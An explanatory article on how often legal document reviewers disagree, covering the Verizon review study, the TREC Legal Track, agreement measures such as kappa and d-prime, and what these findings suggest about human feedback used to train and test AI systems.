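# Disagreement among legal document reviewers and what it shows about human feedback for AI

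## What is legal document review, and why compare it with feedback for AI?

Legal document review means reading documents and marking the ones that a party to a lawsuit or an investigation has to hand over. In a large case, dozens or hundreds of lawyers do this work, many of them hired only for that project. In several studies, researchers had the same documents reviewed more than once and compared the markings, and the reviewers often disagreed. Companies that build AI systems now depend on similar work. People rate what a model has written, and the companies use those ratings to shape the next version. The legal studies are therefore relevant to AI, where it also matters how far many hired readers can stand in for the few people who know the right answer.

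### The request and the duty to search

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand evidence from the other in a stage called discovery. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes a requesting party, which asks for documents it has never seen, and a producing party, which holds the documents and has to search them on its opponent's behalf. Antitrust investigations and freedom of information requests work in much the same way. Many other legal systems have no equivalent. In a German lawsuit, for example, a party can demand only documents it can identify individually.

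The requesting party has to describe what it wants with "reasonable particularity", a standard that The Sedona Conference covers in its *Primer on Crafting eDiscovery Requests with "Reasonable Particularity"*. The descriptions are still broad. *The TREC Legal Track* (Baron, 2007) gives a typical one from a mock antitrust suit against a tobacco company, which asks for all documents about the placement of product logos at events in California. Baron was director of litigation at the US National Archives, which in 2002 and 2003 had to search some 20 million White House emails to answer a real request of 1,726 paragraphs.

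A document is responsive if it falls within a request, even if it is unimportant. Under Rule 26(b)(1) (LexisNexis, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*), a party may obtain anything relevant to a claim or defense if the search is proportional to the needs of the case and the material is not privileged. Privilege protects, among other things, confidential communications between lawyer and client. One relevant passage is enough to make a whole document relevant (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010, *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*). Responsiveness can also depend on context. Oard and Webber imagine an email containing only an enthusiastic yes, whose responsiveness depends on what the previous message proposed.

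The law does not require a perfect search. Under subdivision (g) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a lawyer signs each response to certify that it follows a "reasonable inquiry", and a judge must impose a sanction if a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification. The rule also has lawyers certify that some material is complete and correct, but it applies those words to the disclosures that parties owe each other without being asked. McConnell (2019), writing for defense lawyers, argues that they do not apply to responses to requests. Some writers, including Oard and Webber, sometimes describe a stricter duty, in which the lawyer certifies that the production itself is complete and correct. *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, from Carlton Fields, quotes a committee note that refers to a reasonable effort to make sure the client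 has provided everything responsive.

Because the standard concerns effort, a review can meet it and still miss many relevant documents. The requesting party can't easily tell, and the searchers may not know either. Oard and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers searched 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers believed their queries had found about 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20 percent.

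### Who does the marking

The senior litigator who runs the producing party's case and has to defend the result ultimately judges what counts as responsive, but can't read every document. Volunteers in a 2006 experiment reviewed about 25 documents an hour on average, ranging from 12 to 67 depending on the request, according to Oard and Webber. At 25 an hour, one reader would need 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years, to review a million documents. Verizon's review of 1.6 million documents needed 225 attorneys.

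The work therefore passes from the client to a law firm, hired as outside counsel, and then to contract reviewers, whom the firm or the client hires, often through a staffing or review company. These reviewers do the first-pass review, marking each document for the first time. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, studied the cost of producing electronic documents in 57 cases from eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for about 73 percent of that cost, and the companies had begun to send the first pass to cheaper specialists. Pace and Zakaras caution that their cases are not a representative sample, but they describe a clear incentive to spend less on review.

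A court ruling on overtime pay describes the job in unusual detail. William Henig, a lawyer licensed in New York, sued the firm Quinn Emanuel over two months of contract work in 2012, and the federal judge Ronnie Abrams set out the facts before dismissing the claim (Abrams (2015), in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP*). The pay was a flat $35 an hour, and the hiring interview lasted a few minutes. On the first day, an associate of the firm gave the reviewers a few hours of orientation using 31 slides, 18 of them about the underlying lawsuit and its staffing and 12 about the review. The slides defined the tags reviewers could apply: responsive or not, privileged or not, "key" or "interesting", and not confidential. Henig, who reported no legal experience in the subject of the underlying lawsuit, consulted the slides constantly.

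Henig marked 12,938 documents in 297 hours, or one every 83 seconds, and tagged 10,103 of them responsive. Those went to a second-level team, or to a privilege team if he had also tagged them privileged. Most of the 2,835 he tagged nonresponsive went no further, because the firm checked only a random sample of such documents. Another reviewer would therefore see any document he wrongly tagged responsive, but probably not one he wrongly tagged nonresponsive.

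The two sides disagreed about what the instructions had been. According to the slides, reviewers were to compare each document with the requests, leaving out anything the client had objected to. Henig stated that nobody had ever directed him to the requests themselves, and that the associate had told the group to look for names and terms on a set of lists. The associate testified that if his spoken guidance conflicted with the slides, he would have expected reviewers to follow the spoken guidance. So even on one project with a written protocol and one trainer, people could later dispute which test the reviewers had been applying.

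Judges have also differed over how much judgment the lowest-level reviewers exercise. Abrams held that Henig was practicing law. A few months earlier, a federal appeals court had let a similar suit against another firm, Skadden, go forward. Courthouse News (2015) reported that the reviewer in that case, who earned $25 an hour, alleged that he had checked documents for search terms and sorted them into categories under close supervision. The court accepted for the purpose of the motion that he had exercised no legal judgment at all, but it did not find that this was true. Both accounts may be accurate for the projects they describe. The terms of the work have changed little since. Beacon Hill Legal's *Document Review Opportunities* (2026), a staffing advertisement, offers $24 to $27 an hour and asks for an active law license but no document review experience.

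Experiments have used an even more mixed group of reviewers. The 35 volunteers Baron describes included eight lawyers, ten law students, three paralegals, an archivist and a historian. Together they judged 32,738 documents. The organizers gave them a guide to the software and told them, in essence, to mark a document relevant if it referred to the topic and otherwise to use their best judgment.

The volunteers used their best judgment but interpreted their requests in different ways. The one who had the request about logos at California events looked up "event" in a dictionary, found a very wide definition, and accepted documents about auto racing, a country music festival and an anti-smoking campaign. Another, whose request concerned payments to the film company 20th Century Fox, accepted some documents that never mentioned the company, because the context suggested that it might be involved.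 Most of the others read their requests narrowly. A third volunteer had a request for all documents from 1962 to 1999 that contained warnings used in the United States. The request belonged to a mock lawsuit over defective surgical devices, so the volunteer looked for warnings about faulty devices. There were none in the collection of tobacco papers, and the organizers had to drop the request. None of these readings seems careless, because the wording was open to interpretation and each volunteer had to interpret it alone.

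### Software and the TREC Legal Track

Because reading is slow, lawyers first narrowed collections with keywords and then turned to technology-assisted review, in which people mark some of the documents and software uses those markings to select or classify the rest. In predictive coding, the common form as RAND describes it, attorneys read and mark a sample. The software compares each remaining document with the marked ones and scores it by its estimated probability of being responsive. The attorneys then check a new sample of the software's decisions, the software adjusts its scores, and the cycle repeats until the attorneys' decisions and the software's stop diverging. Each document must be either produced or withheld, so someone has to choose a cutoff score, and attorneys usually read the documents above it before production. At the end of 2011, RAND could find no publicized case in which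 a named party had used the method. By April 2012, as Oard and Webber note, a Virginia court had ordered its use over the other side's objection.

Much of the public evidence on how people and software review documents comes from the TREC Legal Track. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly test of search methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. Research teams search a shared collection, and assessors judge what they find. Baron proposed a track for lawyers after his experience with the White House emails, and it ran for six years from 2006. The organizers used nearly seven million scanned documents from the tobacco lawsuits and, later, about half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Volunteer lawyers wrote fictional complaints and document requests. Oard and colleagues report that the organizers, who wanted assessors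 with some legal background, had to recruit and train hundreds of law students, paralegals and lawyers. In the track's interactive task, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority defined relevance for each request, advised the competing teams, and ruled on their appeals against the assessors' markings. This copied the division of labor between a senior litigator and a review team, and it recorded both the ordinary reviewers' markings and an expert's rulings.

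### How people's judgments train and test AI

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but gives its developers little control over whether its answers are helpful or true. To gain that control, developers collect judgments of the model's answers. Typically a person reads a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one, but sometimes the person instead grades an answer or checks it against a list of criteria. AI feedback means judgments of this kind, from people or from another model, that developers use to train or test a system.

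Training takes far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judges' choices. It assigns each answer a score, r. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model itself to produce answers with high scores.

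Suppose half of the judges prefer A and half prefer B. If the reward model fits those votes exactly, it gives A and B the same score, and the system is trained as if the choice between them does not matter. This happens whether the judges clicked at random or held firm and opposite views, because the votes alone don't show which was the case.

Tests of finished systems use similar material. A grader, often a language model with written instructions, scores the outputs, and developers check its scores against a smaller set of human ones. This work gets harder as systems become more capable. Almost anyone can compare two short answers about cooking, but few people can say which of two long computer programs contains a hidden security flaw. Feedback is scalable if its supply and quality can keep up as outputs become more numerous and harder to judge.

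In both document review and AI feedback, a few people know what they want but have too many items to judge themselves. In document review, this person is the litigator. In AI feedback, it may be a physician or whoever wrote a company's policy on model behavior. They write instructions, train others briefly and use software to extend those people's judgments to more items. There is usually no independent answer key. A radiologist's reading can be compared with a later biopsy, but the only check on one person's decision that an email is responsive is another person's decision. Some AI outputs can be checked independently, by running a program or having a computer verify a formal proof, but advice, summaries and explanations mostly cannot.

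How far the legal findings apply to feedback for AI depends on two differences. The first is the question people are asked. A legal reviewer usually decides yes or no about a fixed text, whereas someone judging AI outputs often has to compare answers that are each better in some way, weighing accuracy against clarity or caution. People who rank two answers differently may therefore be using different standards, while reviewers who disagree about an email may only be drawing the line in different places.

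The other difference is that training can make rare mistakes by the judges common, because it changes the text they judge. If the judges of a language model tend to prefer long and confident answers, training will make its answers longer and more confident. Legal reviewers who tend to overlook long attachments do not change the emails they review. Technology-assisted review also learns from fallible markings, but the software can only choose among existing documents, while training can push a language model to produce new text that its judges wrongly approve.

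## How often did reviewers agree in the Verizon study, and how is agreement measured?

In 2005 the telephone company Verizon was buying a competitor, MCI, and the US Department of Justice asked it for documents to judge whether the merger would harm competition. Verizon collected 2.3 million files from 83 employees, removed duplicates and had 225 attorneys review the remaining 1,600,047. The review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months and cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document. Verizon then handed over 176,440 documents.

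According to *Mandating Reasonableness in a Reasonable Inquiry* (Oot, Kershaw and Roitblat, 2010), Patrick Oot was one of two Verizon lawyers who managed the review and came away wanting an alternative. With the consultant Anne Kershaw and the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, he turned the finished review into an experiment, which they described in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009). They argued that because courts accept review by people as a reasonable effort, relying on software should also be reasonable if it agreed with the original review at least as often as a second group of people did.

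To test this, the researchers measured how often a second group of reviewers agreed with the original one. They drew a random sample of 5,000 documents and, about two years after the original review, gave it to two teams of five. These reviewers had experience with the subject matter and worked for a company that specializes in legal review. They received the same training materials as the original attorneys but did not see the original markings. The original review had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents responsive. Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438, about 2.5 and 3 times as many.

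The two teams disagreed about 1,487 documents. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator, then decided which team was right about each one, a step called adjudication.

Two companies that sell review software volunteered to classify the whole collection. To keep them anonymous, a coin flip decided which company's system was called C and which D. One company used predictive coding, starting from the 5,000 documents with the two teams' markings as corrected by the litigator. The other did not use review teams. OrcaTec's *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010) explains that this company worked from the Justice Department's request, the reviewers' training documents and its own ontology, a structured list of concepts and the links between them. The company also sent about thirty written questions to a senior litigator and employed linguists, lawyers and statisticians to refine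 its queries. Each company finished in under four weeks. Neither saw the original markings, and the organizers asked them to match human review rather than to do their best.

### Five ways to measure one disagreement

All the usual measures of agreement between two reviewers start from four counts. For Team A and Team B they are:

| | Team B: responsive | Team B: nonresponsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
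| Team A: responsive | 580 | 629 | 1,209 |
| Team A: nonresponsive | 858 | 2,933 | 3,791 |
| Total | 1,438 | 3,562 | 5,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of all documents that both teams marked the same way:

(both + neither) / all = (580 + 2,933) / 5,000 = 70.3%

This figure is the easiest to understand, but it gives equal weight to agreements to accept a document and agreements to reject one. Both teams rejected 2,933 of the 3,513 documents they agreed on, and many of those were probably easy to reject.

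Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, leaves the rejected documents out. It is the number of documents both teams marked responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them did:

both / (both + only A + only B) = 580 / 2,067 = 28.1%

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated this figure from the published counts. It means that both teams marked only 28.1% of the documents that at least one of them marked responsive. Because overlap ignores documents that both teams rejected, adding another million of them to the sample would not change it. Overlap also falls when one team marks more documents than the other, but that explains little here. If Team B had marked the same number of documents but included all of Team A's, overlap would have been 84%.

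Positive agreement uses the same three counts but gives the shared documents double weight:

2 × both / (2 × both + only A + only B) = 1,160 / 2,647 = 43.8%

Positive agreement falls between the share of Team A's responsive documents that Team B also marked responsive (48.0%) and the share of Team B's that Team A also marked responsive (40.3%). It can be calculated from overlap alone, since an overlap of J always gives a positive agreement of 2J / (1 + J). Positive agreement of 44% and overlap of 28% therefore describe the same result. Roitblat and colleagues also report negative agreement, the same calculation for nonresponsive documents, which is 79.8%.

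Kappa starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce. Suppose each team had kept its own marking rate, 24.18% for Team A and 28.76% for Team B, but had picked its documents at random. They would both have marked a document responsive 7.0% of the time and both have rejected it 54.0% of the time:

expected agreement = (0.2418 × 0.2876) + (0.7582 × 0.7124) = 0.610

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.703 − 0.610) / (1 − 0.610) = 0.238

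A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so the two teams got about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They agreed on 70% of the documents, but would have agreed on 61% if each team had marked documents at random at its own rate. Kappa takes those rates as given and does not show why reviewers differ. Two careless teams can get the same kappa as two careful teams that understood the request differently.

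A reviewer's decisions depend on how well the reviewer can tell responsive documents from nonresponsive ones, and on the reviewer's threshold, meaning how much relevance the reviewer requires before marking a document responsive. The last measure, d-prime, tries to separate these two things, which the other measures mix together. OrcaTec's *Optimal document decisioning* (2011), a blog post by Roitblat, traces d-prime to wartime work on radar and explains it with a hearing test in which a listener has to say whether a very faint tone has sounded. Some listeners hear better, while others are just quicker to say yes, perhaps because they earn a dollar for each tone they catch and lose only 50 cents for a false alarm.

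To calculate d-prime, one set of markings has to serve as the answer key. The hit rate is the share of the key's responsive documents that the reviewer also marked, and the false alarm rate is the share of the key's nonresponsive documents that the reviewer marked anyway:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If Team A's markings are the answer key, Team B's hit rate is 580 / 1,209, or 48.0%, and its false alarm rate is 858 / 3,791, or 22.6%. Team B's score is then −0.05 − (−0.75) = 0.70. If Team B's markings are the answer key instead, Team A scores 0.68.

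A d-prime of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of document apart, and there is no upper limit. A reviewer with a d-prime of 0.70 who saw one responsive and one nonresponsive document side by side would pick the responsive one about 69% of the time. This calculation assumes that the apparent relevance of each kind of document follows a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide, which nobody checked for these documents. D-prime also doesn't measure the reviewer's threshold, which is how relevant a document must seem before the reviewer marks it responsive. A reviewer with an excellent d-prime and a very strict threshold would still withhold most of what the other side had asked for.

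### When responsive documents are rare

Raw agreement with the original review was 75.6% for Team A, 72.0% for Team B, and 83.2% and 83.6% for the two systems. A reviewer who marked every document nonresponsive without reading any would have scored higher than all four, agreeing with the original review on 4,512 of the 5,000 documents, or 90.2%.

This happens because prevalence, the share of documents in a collection that are truly responsive, is low. The original review put it at a little under 10%. When nearly everything is nonresponsive, most agreement is about nonresponsive documents. Even a reviewer who marks some documents as responsive can also gain raw agreement by marking fewer, without getting any better at the task. The table below shows each measure for the four later reviews and for the reviewer who marks nothing. It uses the original review as the key and is based on counts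 that Roitblat and colleagues published.

| | Marked responsive | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Overlap | Positive agreement | Kappa | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 67.1% | 15.8% | 27.3% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 77.6% | 20.5% | 34.1% | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 37.8% | 0.29 | 1.19 |
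| Marks nothing | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

System C's raw agreement was 7.6 points higher than Team A's, but almost seven of those points come from a difference in the agreement expected by chance. System C marked 16% of documents responsive and Team A marked 24%, so System C was closer to the review it was compared with, which had marked 10%, simply because it marked fewer documents. The systems still score higher than the teams on the measures that account for this, and their d-primes are clearly higher. The two teams' d-primes are practically the same, which Roitblat uses in his blog post to argue that Team B was more willing than Team A to mark a document responsive but no better at recognizing a responsive one.

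Prevalence still affects the measures that correct for chance. For example, two reviewers might each mark 80% of the truly responsive documents and 10% of the nonresponsive ones, and make their mistakes independently. The following table applies these same rates to different collections.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa | d-prime, with one reviewer as the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
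| 50% | 75% | 57% | 0.49 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 81% | 27% | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 82% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

As responsive documents become rarer, raw agreement rises and the other measures fall sharply. At 1% prevalence, most of the documents that each reviewer marks as responsive are false alarms, and the two reviewers' false alarms are mostly on different documents. Even d-prime falls, although it is supposed to measure ability alone. Both reviewers would have a d-prime of 2.12 at any prevalence if they were scored against the true answers. When they are scored against each other, the other reviewer's mistakes also lower each one's score.

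This makes it hard to compare agreement across studies. Roitblat and colleagues mention that the TREC Legal Track sampled documents differently, but they still call its levels of agreement similar to theirs, which is true only of the raw percentages. Second assessors at TREC agreed with the first ones about 76% of the time in one year and 71% in another. The organizers had deliberately chosen equal numbers of documents that the first assessor had called relevant and not relevant. In such a sample, chance agreement is exactly 50% whatever the second assessor does, so those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.5 and 0.4. Teams A and B had almost the same raw agreement, but their kappa was 0.24. That doesn't prove the TREC assessors were more consistent, since a balanced sample pushes kappa up.

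AI developers run into the same problem when they test a grader on a rule that few outputs break. If 2% of outputs break it, a grader that never flags anything agrees with perfect human judges 98% of the time.

### How the answer key decides the score

Search researchers usually report recall, precision and F1, and all three require a gold standard, a set of answers that counts as correct. Recall is the share of the responsive documents that a review found. Precision is the share of the documents it marked that really were responsive. With the original review as the gold standard, Team A found 238 of 488 responsive documents among the 1,209 it marked:

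recall = 238 / 488 = 48.8%

precision = 238 / 1,209 = 19.7%

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 28.0%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't get a high F1 just by marking every document relevant. F1 has the same value as positive agreement, but interpreting it as F1 means assuming that one reviewer is right, rather than treating both as equals.

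Grossman and Cormack asked what would happen with a different gold standard. They took the two teams' shared decisions as correct, and where the teams had differed they took the litigator's ruling. Team A's markings stayed exactly as they were:

| | Gold standard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Original review | 48.8% | 19.7% | 28% |
| Team A | Adjudicated answers | 77.1% | 60.9% | 68% |
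| Team B | Original review | 53.9% | 18.3% | 27% |
| Team B | Adjudicated answers | 83.6% | 55.5% | 67% |

The choice of answer key would matter in court. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) write in *Humans Against the Machines* that a response to a document request typically needs recall of 75 to 80 percent. Both teams reach that range when scored against the adjudicated answers, but fall far short when scored against the original review.

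Much of the improvement comes from how the adjudicated key was built. Of its 955 responsive documents, 580 were included without further checking because both teams had marked them responsive. The other 375 or so (the published totals are off by one document) were disputed documents that the litigator ruled responsive, only about a quarter of the 1,487 he reviewed. Both teams therefore got full credit for the 580, and any mistake they shared was counted as correct.

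Some of those 580 documents may not have been responsive. The published counts imply that the original attorneys had marked only 152 of them responsive, and the litigator, who rejected most of the disputed documents, might have rejected some of these too. If he had rejected half of the 580 and nothing else had changed, Team A's F1 would have dropped from 68% to 48%. He also never saw the 139 documents that the original review had marked responsive and both new teams had rejected.

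The original review scores no better when it is measured against the adjudicated key. It had marked 216 of the 955 documents in the key, a recall of 23%, and its precision was 44%. Concluding that a review costing $13.6 million missed more than three-quarters of the responsive documents requires assuming that the two later teams were right whenever they agreed. There is reason to doubt this, because both teams marked far more documents than the original reviewers had, and far more than the litigator accepted when the teams disagreed. Without that assumption, the counts show only that at least one of the three groups marked 2,206 of the 5,000 documents responsive, and that all three marked the same 152, or 7% of those 2,206.

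Roitblat and colleagues wrote that they lacked a solid enough foundation to say which documents were really relevant, and they reported recall and precision only so that readers could compare the results with other studies. They had good reason to distrust the original markings, because few of the 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues or the case strategy when they started, and long hours almost certainly made them tired and inattentive. Keeling and colleagues, on the opposite side of the debate, also object to using those markings as the standard. They argue that a small team of knowledgeable attorneys should have supplied it, and that a key compiled from the decisions of more than 200 people contains all the inconsistency that the study was measuring.

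### What the comparison with software supports

The researchers scored the two systems only against the original review, because one system had learned from the adjudicated answers and would have had an unfair advantage if those were the answer key. Measured against the original review, the systems had F1 scores of 34% and 38%, and the teams had 28% and 27%. Grossman and Cormack, who favor technology-assisted review, call this result inconclusive. The gap between people and software is at most about ten points, while Team A's score changed by forty points when a different answer key was used.

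Keeling and colleagues are lawyers and consultants who use predictive coding in almost all their own cases, but they object to the claim that it outperforms people. They argue that access to the adjudicated answers biased even the published comparison in the software's favor. This objection is weaker than it looks, because neither company saw the original markings, which were the answer key. The adjudicated answers agreed with the original review on only 79.8% of documents, with a d-prime of 0.84. Both systems did better than that, so they could not have achieved their scores by copying those answers. It also doesn't matter which system had access to them, because both systems scored higher than both teams on every measure of agreement in the table.

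They also point out that Team B's recall of 53.9% was slightly higher than either system's, and that recall is the measure courts care about most. But Team B's figure is based on 488 documents and has a standard error of 2.3 points, so its lead over System D's 52.7% could be due to chance. Team B also marked 29% of the sample, while System D marked 17% of the collection. With a cutoff low enough to mark the same share, System D would presumably have found more of the responsive documents.

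A more serious problem is that agreement with a fallible review can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. People judge the same text somewhat differently on different days, so when two groups review the same documents, the inconsistencies of both groups reduce their agreement. Software applies its rules the same way each time, so only the original attorneys' inconsistency reduces its agreement with them. Roitblat and colleagues give this explanation themselves. Software that had learned roughly the same rules as the new teams, and understood the documents no better, could therefore still have agreed with the original review more often than they did. This consistency is useful to a litigant, but it would also make the software repeat any mistake in its rules across the whole collection.

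The human teams may also have faced a harder test. They worked from the written training materials two years after the original review. If the original attorneys had picked up a narrower idea of responsiveness from conversations with their supervisors, the new teams couldn't have learned it. That would help explain why they marked so many more documents, although the study can't confirm this. Both software companies had some help from a senior litigator, who settled disputed documents for one and answered questions for the other. The teams had no such help while they were marking, so no one can tell from the published comparison how much of the difference came from the software.

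Oot's position casts more doubt on the adjudicated answers than on the main result. He co-wrote the study and was a lawyer for the company whose documents he was judging. According to the main paper, he had not participated in the original review, but in the law review article Oot and colleagues describe him spending long hours managing it. He was also nominated for a Verizon award in 2006 for his key role in the response to the Justice Department, according to a speaker biography from ACC, an association of in-house lawyers. The two papers' accounts can both be true if he supervised the attorneys without marking documents himself. He did not see either team's decisions when he ruled. But Keeling and colleagues are too generous in calling him a neutral adjudicator, and no second expert repeated his rulings to show how consistent they were.

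The other two authors had interests too. By 2011 Roitblat was chief scientist of OrcaTec, which sold predictive coding. He wrote in a 2010 post for the company that the authors had no financial relationship with either software provider or with the firm that supplied the review teams, and that they all donated their work. The authors found the software providers through an open invitation in 2006. Three companies replied, and two agreed to the terms. The authors consider the two systems representative of similar products, but a company with a poor system would have had little reason to volunteer.

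In one large collection, two systems agreed with the original review at least as well as two new teams of experienced reviewers did. Roitblat and colleagues estimate that using the systems would have saved at least $5 million. The result supports their legal argument if one accepts that the original kind of review was reasonable, but it does not show that the systems were more accurate than people. Courts have sometimes gone further. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal court approved predictive coding partly because of its "superiority" to the alternatives. Keeling and colleagues report that the court relied heavily on this study and on Grossman and Cormack's later comparison using TREC data.

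The authors could presumably have run a better test by scoring the system that never saw the litigator's answers against those answers, alongside Teams A and B. Both systems had already classified the collection that the 5,000 documents came from. The authors did not publish such a score. It would have needed careful interpretation, because the answer key counts every decision the two teams shared as correct, and the software had no part in creating that key.

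## Do lawyers, trained reviewers or detailed instructions give more consistent judgments?

The reviewers in the Verizon study were attorneys or had experience with legal review, and they still disagreed about many documents. A client who wants more consistent markings could hire people with better credentials, train them for longer or write more detailed instructions. Any of these might make reviewers agree more with each other, agree more with the person in charge, such as the litigator whose view of relevance counts, or be correct more often by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One of these gains doesn't guarantee the others. For example, if a trainer misunderstands a request, the reviewers may all agree on the wrong answer.

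### Seven teams and the same emails

A company choosing a document review provider gave the same emails to five review companies and to its outside counsel, whose markings were supposed to be the standard for picking a winner. When no winner emerged, the company turned to a different law firm that had marked the same documents. *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) analyzes all seven sets of markings, an unusually large comparison of review teams. Barnett and Godjevac both worked for the software company Autonomy, and they recommend predictive coding.

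Each team had six to 17 attorneys. They received about three hours of training in the subject from the outside counsel and the client, an hour on the software, and a binder with the review protocol, the complaint and a list of acronyms. They marked each email and its attachments as one family, and one responsive attachment made the whole family responsive. The teams ran their usual quality checks before handing in their work. After removing families with technical problems or inconsistent markings, Barnett and Godjevac had 12,130 families left, containing 27,654 documents.

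The most selective team, Team D, marked 23% of the families responsive, and the least selective, Team B, marked 54%. The seven teams form 21 pairs, and the published counts give these results:

| | Lowest pair | Average | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 66% (B and D) | 75% | 85% (B and F) |
| Overlap | 32% (D and G) | 49% | 75% (B and F) |
| Kappa | 0.27 (D and G) | 0.47 | 0.70 (B and F) |

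Barnett and Godjevac give 0.34 as the lowest kappa, but their table repeats another pair's value for Teams D and G.

All seven teams agreed on 5,233 families, or 43%, far more than the 3% or so expected if each team had marked families at random at its own rate. But 4,170 of the 5,233 were families that every team rejected. Of the 7,960 families that at least one team marked responsive, all seven marked only 1,063, or 13%. Differences in threshold explain part of the disagreement. Because one team marked 54% of families responsive and another marked 23%, all seven could have agreed on at most 69%.

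The client decided that neither law firm's markings were accurate enough to be a gold standard, and it could not choose between the firms. A developer that sends the same AI outputs to several rating companies could face the same problem, because agreement figures alone don't show which company is best.

Barnett and Godjevac do not identify which two of the seven teams were the law firms. Readers therefore can't check whether the two firms agreed with each other more than the review companies did, or how closely any company matched the firm that had helped train it. The published results measure only how much the teams agreed with each other. They show that attorneys can differ widely after the same short training, but without an untrained team for comparison, they can't show whether the training helped.

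Barnett and Godjevac also made two misleading comparisons with earlier work. In one, they compared their average raw agreement of 75% with overlaps of 42% to 49% among assessors of news articles, which Ellen Voorhees had published in 2000. They could not explain the gap of about 30 points, which exists only because raw agreement and overlap are different measures. Teams A and B, for example, had raw agreement of 75% and an overlap of 55%. The average overlap for all 21 pairs of teams was 49%, so the teams agreed about as well as Voorhees's assessors did.

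Barnett and Godjevac also took their 75% as support for the Verizon study, where the new teams' raw agreement with the original review was similar. But kappa averaged 0.47 among the seven teams and only about 0.15 in the Verizon study. The seven teams may have been more consistent because the client and its lawyers trained them, while Verizon's new teams had only written materials. The higher share of responsive documents in the seven teams' set would also have raised their kappa.

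### Students with and without legal training

Every team in that comparison consisted of attorneys, so it can't show whether legal training matters. *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* (Wang, 2011) describes an experiment Wang ran with Dagobert Soergel that compared four law students with four library and information science students. The law students had worked in law firms or attorneys' offices and knew something about e-discovery. The library students had no legal experience.

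All eight judged the same 400 documents from the TREC Legal Track, 100 for each of four requests. They had the written guidelines that TREC's assessors had used, but they couldn't ask anyone what counted as relevant. For each request, half of the documents were relevant according to the official TREC answers.

| | Law students | Library students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents marked relevant | 65% | 65% |
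| Nonrelevant documents marked nonrelevant | 88% | 82% |
| All documents marked correctly | about 77% | about 73% |
| Documents judged per hour | 30.5 | 26.8 |

The scores in the table only roughly measure agreement with the person in charge. The Topic Authorities had overturned the original markings of 105 of the 400 documents. The other official answers were first-pass markings that nobody had appealed or that were upheld on appeal. By this standard, the law students were slightly better at rejecting nonrelevant documents and no better at recognizing relevant ones.

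The experiment also measured how well the students agreed with one another. Barnett and Godjevac quote mean kappas of 0.38 to 0.69 among the law students, 0.30 to 0.54 among the library students, and 0.47 to 0.61 between the two groups. The law students may have agreed with one another a little more than the library students did, but a law student and a library student agreed about as well as two law students.

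Individuals varied much more than the group averages did. The share of relevant documents that a participant recognized on a single request ranged from 26% to 88%, and both extremes came from law students, though on different requests. The two fastest of the eight participants were law students, and so was the slowest. Faster students were more accurate on one request and less accurate on another, and speed made no difference on the other two. The students' own sense of difficulty was a better guide to accuracy, because they were significantly less accurate on the documents they had marked as difficult.

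Four people are too few to represent a profession, even though 400 documents are enough to measure each person fairly well. The law students' lead of about four points would have disappeared if one of them had scored 16 points lower, and Wang also advises caution about the comparison. Still, the result is evidence against a large advantage for legal training on this task, and it suggests that testing candidates on a sample of the work would reveal more than asking for a degree. The same could apply to hiring people to judge AI outputs, but only where the instructions supply most of the knowledge the judges need.

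The students thought the instructions had done this for one request, about Enron's compliance with an accounting standard. The guidelines included a list of key terms, and all eight students called it the easiest of the four requests. They said they could judge many of the documents without fully understanding them. Each student recognized their highest or second-highest share of relevant documents on that request. However, a last-minute decision had excluded documents whose original markings the Topic Authority had overturned, and students found those documents the hardest on the other requests. The request may have seemed easy because of the sample rather than the guidelines.

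### Short and detailed instructions

*Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) directly tested the value of detailed guidelines. The two assessors, Bryan Toth and Marjorie Desamito, were interns in their final year of high school with no legal training. They judged documents for a TREC request about altering, destroying or keeping documents at Enron.

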